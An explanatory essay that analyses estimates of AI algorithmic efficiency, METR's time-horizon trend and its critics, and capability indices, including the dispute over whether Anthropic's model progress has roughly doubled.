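The slope k is the number of points that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained using the same recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so even with constant compute the frontier would have gained about 0.3 points a year. The actual gain was 0.55. The remaining 0.25 points would require compute to grow about 4.5x a year, close to the rate that Epoch AI measures directly.

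To convert the 0.3 points into saved compute, Ho and colleagues divided by the slope k and took the exponential. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, a given capability needs 6 times less compute each year. The conversion magnifies any error in k. The slope from Llama 2 gives 4x a year and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and they could not explain the difference. The yearly gain in points varies much less, from 0.26 to 0.40. The evidence on how much models improve at constant compute is therefore firmer than the evidence on how much compute a developer saves, although people usually quote the compute figure.

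Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived efficiency from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute. If Y is the horizon and γ its sensitivity to effective compute, then

growth of A = (growth of Y) / γ − growth of C

with all growth rates in logarithms. They estimated γ by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. It came out at about 0.45, which means that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. A horizon that doubles every seven months then requires effective compute to grow nearly 14x a year. If training compute supplies 3.9x of that, the remaining 3.5x must come from algorithms.

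That 3.5x is also their published estimate, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Unlike the perplexity study, it includes training after pretraining and concerns tasks with some economic value. Its main weakness is that γ comes from only two model families, neither at the frontier.

### Catching up with an old frontier

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated far higher rates by measuring how quickly later developers catch up. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI for models released between 2023 and 2025. For score thresholds five points apart, he tracked over time the least compute any model had used to reach each one, and fitted a line to it. At the median threshold, compute fell 16-fold per year. A weighted average, using weights he chose himself, gave 57-fold,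 the source of the "60×" in his title.

Estimates for individual thresholds ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest comes from a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, and no one believes that algorithms improved that much in a week. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month compounds to 5^12, or roughly 240 million-fold, over a year.

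A critic suggested that Scher's result was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still stand, namely that developers of newer models have had more opportunity to tune them to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for every answer. Considering other evidence as well, Scher estimates 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

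The dispute was mostly about what to call the quantity. Scher expected the compute needed to reach one particular score to fall 20-fold in the following year, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold. But the critic thought that this number overstates even catch-up algorithmic progress.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, is one reason why catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Scher counts such gains because later developers can use existing models. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate. Ho notes that the usual compute figure for the small model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

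| Estimate | What the rate describes | Growth factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet on images, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7x | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given perplexity, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Efficiency implied by time horizons, 2019 to 2025 | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a given capability score | 6x | 1x to 50x |
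| MIRI | Least compute with which any model reached a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16x or 57x | 2x to 200x around Scher's own 20x |

After reviewing most of this literature, Ho put software progress at around 10x a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he said his estimate might change from one day to the next. He prefers "software" to "algorithmic" because he thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. All the studies of language models find that efficiency grows, probably by several times a year, but a figure like "3x" or "10x" omits most of the information unless it is clear which quantity it describes.

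### Gains that grow with compute

Ho points out that gains of 10x a year would compound to about a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the designs of the two models are not very different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the source of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a figure based on their reading of the 2024 perplexity study.

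They trained small transformers and removed one innovation at a time to see how much compute each had saved. Most innovations saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7x, but all the changes together saved only 7.9x compared with an older LSTM network. Even after they included published estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total at small scale stayed below 100x.

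In larger training runs, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9x at a modest level of performance to 29x at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the two curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule, which divides compute better between model size and data, contributes a factor of 3.7, and the innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale contribute 2.6. These multiply to about 3,400, or 2.1x a year since 2012.

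In this account, A depends on C. Suppose that the error of the old method falls in proportion to C^(−p) and that of the new method to C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). The efficiency of the new method is the ratio of the two:

A ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, even without new inventions, modern transformers' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as compute grows at its historical rate of 4.1x a year. This corresponds to A growing roughly as C^0.35.

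The equation E = C · A still holds at any moment, but a forecaster can no longer choose the growth rates of C and A separately. If compute grows 4x a year, A grows 1.6x. If compute stops growing, so does A, and a forecaster who assumed A would keep growing 1.6x a year would wrongly predict a sevenfold gain over four years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this error as mistaking one algorithm's growing lead over its predecessor for a steady supply of new algorithms.

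The measured rate also depends on the reference algorithm. One series of modern transformers, built as "mixtures of experts" that use only part of the network for each word, improves 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so its growth rate is zero. *Situational Awareness* takes its half OOM a year from periods that began in 2012, which for language models include the switch to transformers. GPT-4 was already a transformer. On METR's definition, progress after GPT-4 has to be measured against the algorithms of GPT-4's time, so the advantage over LSTMs is irrelevant.

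Compute also limits algorithmic efficiency because developers need chips to test new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the model also includes human researchers, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead. Aschenbrenner expected compute growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s, when spending would reach its limits, and algorithmic progress to slow with investment. If algorithmic efficiency depends on compute, the slowdown would be deeper than the sum of two separate slowdowns.

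The evidence for scale dependence has weak points. Ho objects that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the results for large models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they did not test data quality. In the perplexity study, versions of the formula whose exponents changed over time predicted held-out data almost as well as the version with a constant yearly gain, so the study's data fit either account.

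Ho's other objection is that capabilities improved during the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little. Scale dependence cannot easily explain that, but better data can. He concludes that scale dependence and better data both matter and that neither fully accounts for the measured rates. This seems right. The experiments show that A is not a single number, but not that progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

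### The 2024 forecast at the end of 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, training compute has roughly followed the essay's trend. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply growth of 1.4 OOMs in 28 months, or 0.6 OOMs a year. The essay projects growth of 2 to 3 OOMs over GPT-4 by the end of 2027, which would require a training run 4 to 40 times as large as Grok 4's.

The efficiency term is practically impossible to check. Ho's interval of 2x to 50x a year amounts to 1.2 to 6.8 OOMs over four years, a range wider than Aschenbrenner's forecast of 5 OOMs for compute and efficiency combined.

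Much of the visible progress since 2024 has come from unhobbling. Aschenbrenner complained that models mostly did not reason before answering, could not use a computer and could not work alone for long. He expected developers to fix all of this, and they largely have. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, though they cost more to run.

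The essay's deadline for an automated AI researcher is still a year away. The models in Epoch AI's office trial fell short of its standard for an employee, but models have come much closer to that standard than most readers expected in 2024. Aschenbrenner's description of what AI would learn to do has held up well. That is weak evidence for his method of counting orders of magnitude, because much of the improvement came from the one term he never counted.

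## METR's time horizon and the claim that AI doubles every seven months

The popular claim that AI doubles every seven months comes from METR's time horizon, a measure of task length. This measure includes the gains Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, because METR tests complete AI agents (models with tools, working in a loop) on tasks they either finish or fail.

### From timed experts to a trend line

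*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, for example, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes about eight. The remaining 7 are eight-hour problems in machine learning research.

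METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and timed them. They had about five years of experience on average, and their attempts totaled 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

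Twelve frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 1 on very short tasks towards 0 on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are constants that differ from model to model. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

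The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, which is almost 12 doublings in about six years. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That is growth of 3.4x a year, with a range of 2.9x to 4.6x.

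METR's method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates aren't used to estimate them. The slope of the trend is also more reliable than any single model's horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the trend line would be about as steep.

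### The faster trend since 2024

By early 2025 the newest models were above the trend line. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised suite of 228 tasks, after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The doubling time over the whole period from 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
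|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4x |
| 2019 to late 2025, old or revised tasks | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6x |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10x |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17x |
| Recent trend as of spring 2026 | about 105 days | 11x |
| Recent trend as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10x |

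The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The trend line became steeper because its start fell and its end rose, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

METR described the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as 20% faster progress. The doubling time shrank by about a fifth, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26% and the yearly growth factor by half. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* handles the conversion more carefully. It puts recent growth at 10x a year, against 3.3x on the original trend, and calls this twice as fast "in log space", although the yearly growth factor is three times as large. It also says that horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about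 10x a year, and leans towards calling this a coincidence.

The post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but the latest figures show little sign of that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal and Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), both wrote that the original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, but that figure matches the trend since 2023 in the January revision. A reader who compares it with 3.6 months will conclude that little has changed since the original study, although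 the rate has almost doubled.

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* predicted that agents would perform a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend held for two to four more years. Models reached that level on METR's scale in 20 months.

### Task length and working time

Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026) describes METR's project as a way to measure "how long AI systems could work on their own". This is probably the most common misreading of the metric, and the word "horizon" makes it an easy mistake. A January 2026 METR note by one of the study's main authors defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

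"Serial" excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves. A model that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could have solved them all in an hour. METR means work more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem. An agent's running time is also a poor guide to the length of a task, since an agent can run all day on a job that an expert would finish in a morning.

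### Software tasks and other work

A time horizon describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, come with complete instructions, and can be scored by a computer. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about 2 hours on METR's software tasks at the time.

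Even within software, how long a task takes people may be a bad guide to how hard it is for AI. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it. The note's author still doesn't know why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to simple spatial problems that people solve quickly but are hard for models, and to jobs that would take people an extremely long time but models very little.

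The time horizon also depends on whose time is measured. The professionals METR timed were unfamiliar with the code, as a new employee would be. When Kwa and colleagues tried some real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The models' results matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

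The November 2026 update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. The horizons implied by METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are unreliable because Naam had to extrapolate METR's horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But only an enormous error in the extrapolation would close the gap, and METR's own results on messy tasks also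 suggest a gap in the same direction.

### Success half the time

METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that the 80% horizon was 25 minutes. "GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks" and "GPT-5 can do 25-minute tasks" therefore summarize the same curve equally well. The two figures differ by a factor of 5.5, or about two and a half doublings, which took around 17 months on the original trend.

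These two numbers also fix the slope. METR's formula for the horizon at any success rate p is

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

and for GPT-5 it gives a β of about 0.8. The curve is shallow, so the model has a fair chance at tasks far beyond its horizon and fails fairly often at tasks well within it. It would complete about one in four eight-hour tasks. For 95% success, the formula gives a horizon of less than four minutes, but METR considers its task suite too small to measure reliability that high.

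The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, some of which are harder for AI than others of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Employers could delegate a good deal of two-hour work to GPT-5 if they knew which tasks it reliably completes, but otherwise they would have to check everything.

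In the original study, the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. The choice of success rate therefore greatly changed estimates of what a model could do but barely changed the trend. By early 2026, the choice had begun to affect the trend too. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, far above the earlier trend line, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that its 80% horizon, little more than an hour, lay roughly on a straight line through earlier models.

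### Twice the task length

Many other claims resemble the British report that AI becomes "twice as good" every seven months. The website Aigazine wrote that a seven-month "doubling time for capability" had shortened to around four months. Nguyen and Fithian mention that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law.

To see what a doubling amounts to, suppose a model has a one-hour horizon, its successor has a two-hour horizon, and both have success curves with the same slope as GPT-5's. The chance of completing a one-hour task rises from 50% to 64%, and the chance of completing a two-hour task rises from 36% to 50%. This is a clear improvement, but few people would call a worker who succeeds 64% of the time twice as good as one who succeeds 50% of the time.

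A doubled time horizon does not mean twice as much automation. METR's January note observes that a model needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work. Some jobs are not worth handing over until the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Converting horizons into hours saved would require data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing the model's work, which METR's task results do not include.

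Doubling the length of a task adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4 at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at an hour. Part of the rapid growth since 2024 may therefore come from models passing through a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

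The doubling time also depends on when the timing of human work starts. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems whose time labels assume an engineer who already knows the code. Leaving out the time needed to learn the code shortens quick tasks proportionally more than slow ones. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. These rates are equivalent to growth of 37x and 5.9x per year, for models from much the same period.

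### Wide intervals and a short supply of long tasks

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. News reports tend to quote the estimate to the minute but omit the interval. According to the January note, it is unclear whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

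*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an even wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra took the 12-hour estimate as a sign that the guess was much too low, without taking the number literally.

Reasonable changes to the statistics also shift the estimate a lot, as METR (2026) showed in March. Leaving out the tasks whose descriptions are public reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved the model's results. This happened because Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. A logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower, which pushes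 the 50% point towards longer tasks.

The main difficulty was a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, none was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. As *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains, the interval depends mostly on tasks that a model completes about half the time, and the suite contained few of these for the best models. This shortage affects the upper limit most, because a model that passes most of the available tasks might be slightly or far more capable than those tasks require.

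Claude Mythos Preview reached this ceiling in May 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At that spring's pace, models took about nine months to go from 8.5 to 55 hours, so this one estimate was too noisy to show whether progress had sped up or slowed down. The November update raises the ceiling by adding much longer tasks, but human times are hardest to obtain for long tasks.

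### Nathan Witkin's criticism

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the harshest well-known critique, mainly targets those human times. METR recruited its professionals mostly through its employees' networks, and each task in the original study had only about three successful attempts. The professionals earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for the fastest person on a task. Witkin argues that an ordinary participant still earned more by working slowly. On short tasks, people also spent much of their time reading instructions, and METR's own maintainers were far quicker than contractors. Witkin concludes that the human times are too long, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

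Witkin also objects to the tasks. METR drew most of its longer tasks from a collection in which about a third had published solutions, which models may have seen in training. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, the half closest to real work. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

The usual reply is that the slope matters more than the level. METR calculated that if all horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, its forecasts would shift by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each, or one year at the current pace. Kwa and colleagues also found similar trends on messier and tidier tasks, even though success rates differed.

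Witkin answers that the errors need not be uniform. If specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, the long tasks are shorter than METR believes and the true trend is flatter. METR's confidence intervals do not cover this possibility, because METR calculates them as if each human time were exactly known. In a discussion at Transformer, Witkin responded to the point about similar trends in other fields by saying that those measurements share many of the same faults.

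*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this argument by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so at least one flaw in the human times understates the models' horizons.

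The analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the slope of the trend. But even if METR had overstated the length of the longest tasks tenfold and the shortest not at all, a rough calculation puts the growth from GPT-2 to o3 at 330-fold instead of 3,300-fold, and the doubling time at between nine and ten months instead of seven. Witkin's objections therefore weaken any claim that a model can do "five hours of human work" far more than they weaken the evidence for the long-run trend.

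The same tenfold error would matter more for the recent acceleration. On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is only six doublings, and the error would remove more than half of them. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a milder version of this concern. Most of the longer tasks rely on estimated times, so if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

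## Capability indices and the finding that progress doubled at Anthropic

The public evidence that progress has doubled at Anthropic comes mainly from a capability index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Researchers built such indices because the percentage score on a single benchmark is a poor guide to the speed of progress.

### From percentages to one number

A benchmark's useful range is often narrower than 0% to 100%. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25%, and mistakes in the official answers can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Within that range, some points are much harder to gain than others.

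To get round this, Ho and colleagues assumed in their *Rosetta Stone* paper that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α is large if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models reach that level.

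Suppose D is 0, α is 1, and the best model's capability rises by one unit a year, from −3 to 3. Its yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The score more than doubles in each of the first two years and gains only 7 points in the last, although capability rose at a constant rate. Using the formula in reverse to calculate capability from the scores turns this curve back into a straight line.

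The reversed formula can also compare models that were never scored on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 27% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 88%. With a slope of 1, X is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and Y is two units above it, so Y is three units above X. If Y scores 27% on a harder benchmark and model Z scores 88%, Z is three units above Y and six above X. In practice the slopes are also unknown, and a computer searches for the values of α, C and D that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

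A single number per model doesn't show what each model is especially good at. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's models tended to do the opposite.

Researchers also have to choose the scale's zero and unit, because the scores don't determine either. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves the differences between them unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves all predicted scores unchanged. The paper set zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark called WinoGrande, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the paper's scale, those two models score 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5 is therefore 46% higher on the paper's scale and 15% higher on the ECI, but these percentages are meaningless because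 they depend on where zero is set. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points, and the paper's trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

Epoch AI agrees that absolute ECI values are meaningless, but describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Every claim that progress on the index has accelerated depends on the scale being linear.

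### The acceleration of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster, in points per year, in April 2024. METR's time horizon, plotted on a logarithmic scale, began rising 40% faster in October of that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this more thoroughly by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's error in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It also ran the test on daily values interpolated between releases, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

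Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines fit them best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well. The test therefore supports a speed-up but doesn't show whether progress sped up once or keeps speeding up, which matters far more for forecasts.

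WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train their models. The acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

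The industry's best public score shows no second acceleration in the following two years. It rose 20 points in the nearly 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, or about 18 points a year. Over the next ten months it rose at about 15 points a year, reaching 162.5 by June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI's data.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's own index, the AECI, suggested a much more sudden change. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, scores roughly 153, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, scores roughly 161. At the earlier pace of just under 16 points a year, an 8-point gain would have taken about six months, so Anthropic seemed to have made six months of progress in two months.

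Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to its scores and published the slopes for several positions of the bend. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.3) with the bend at Opus 4.6. Moving the bend by ten weeks more than doubled the apparent acceleration because the second slope was fitted to so few models.

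Ramez Naam, who also criticized METR's chart, converted the Mythos score to the public ECI scale and found it about on trend. His estimate is also weak, because he had a Claude model do the conversion and at least one older score on the resulting chart does not match Epoch AI's. But the two results can both be correct. The AECI includes internal benchmarks, and Anthropic may have improved its models more on the tests it watches most closely. Converting the score to the public scale would remove part of that gain.

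Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old AECI trend. This fits a single jump, perhaps from a larger model, as well as it fits a lasting change of pace.

### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR had more data for the assessment it published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and saw scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise constant pace. The internal models don't fit that account, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

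AECI scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. "Twice as fast" is therefore a ratio of two slopes, each in index points per year, and doesn't mean that Anthropic's models became twice as capable in a year. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the current slope at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

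The same change looks very different in other units. When it launched the ECI, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that also held for the AECI, horizons would grow about 8x a year at the earlier slope and more than 50x at the current one. The numbers are even larger for effective compute. In the *Rosetta Stone* estimates, training compute grew 4.5x a year and efficiency 6x, so effective compute grew 27x, and 1.9 times that pace on a log scale would be more than 500x a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats METR's finding as a doubling in the growth of effective compute. This goes beyond what METR measured, because it assumes, reasonably, that the AECI rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

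The confidence interval covers only the noise within one analysis. Under other reasonable choices of analysis, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4, and METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise only made up for that. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

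METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz calls this wider range a confidence interval, but it is a judgement that also draws on evidence Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can inspect the 1.9 figure but not most of METR's reasons for believing something close to it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the redactions and the range of estimates among the report's important limitations, and adds that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

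Even with the internal models, the shape of the acceleration remains uncertain. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the scores well. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the index reliably showed a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but those simulations used a single, clean change of slope, and real scores have been harder to interpret.

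| Series | Change of slope | New slope divided by old |
|---|---|---|
| Best public ECI score | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| AECI, bend at Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.86 |
| AECI, bend at Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.3 |
| AECI with unreleased models | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers included | October 2025 | 1.4 |
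| AECI, with a separate jump at Mythos | April 2026 | 1.63 |

### One company and the whole industry

The two figures of 1.9 in the table describe different events, so it would be wrong to multiply them and conclude that AI now progresses 3.6 times as fast as in 2023. The forum user nostalgebraist, writing after METR's report, explained why in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's rate of progress did not change at that time. Anthropic sped up in late 2025, by about as much. Each company sped up once and then led the field.

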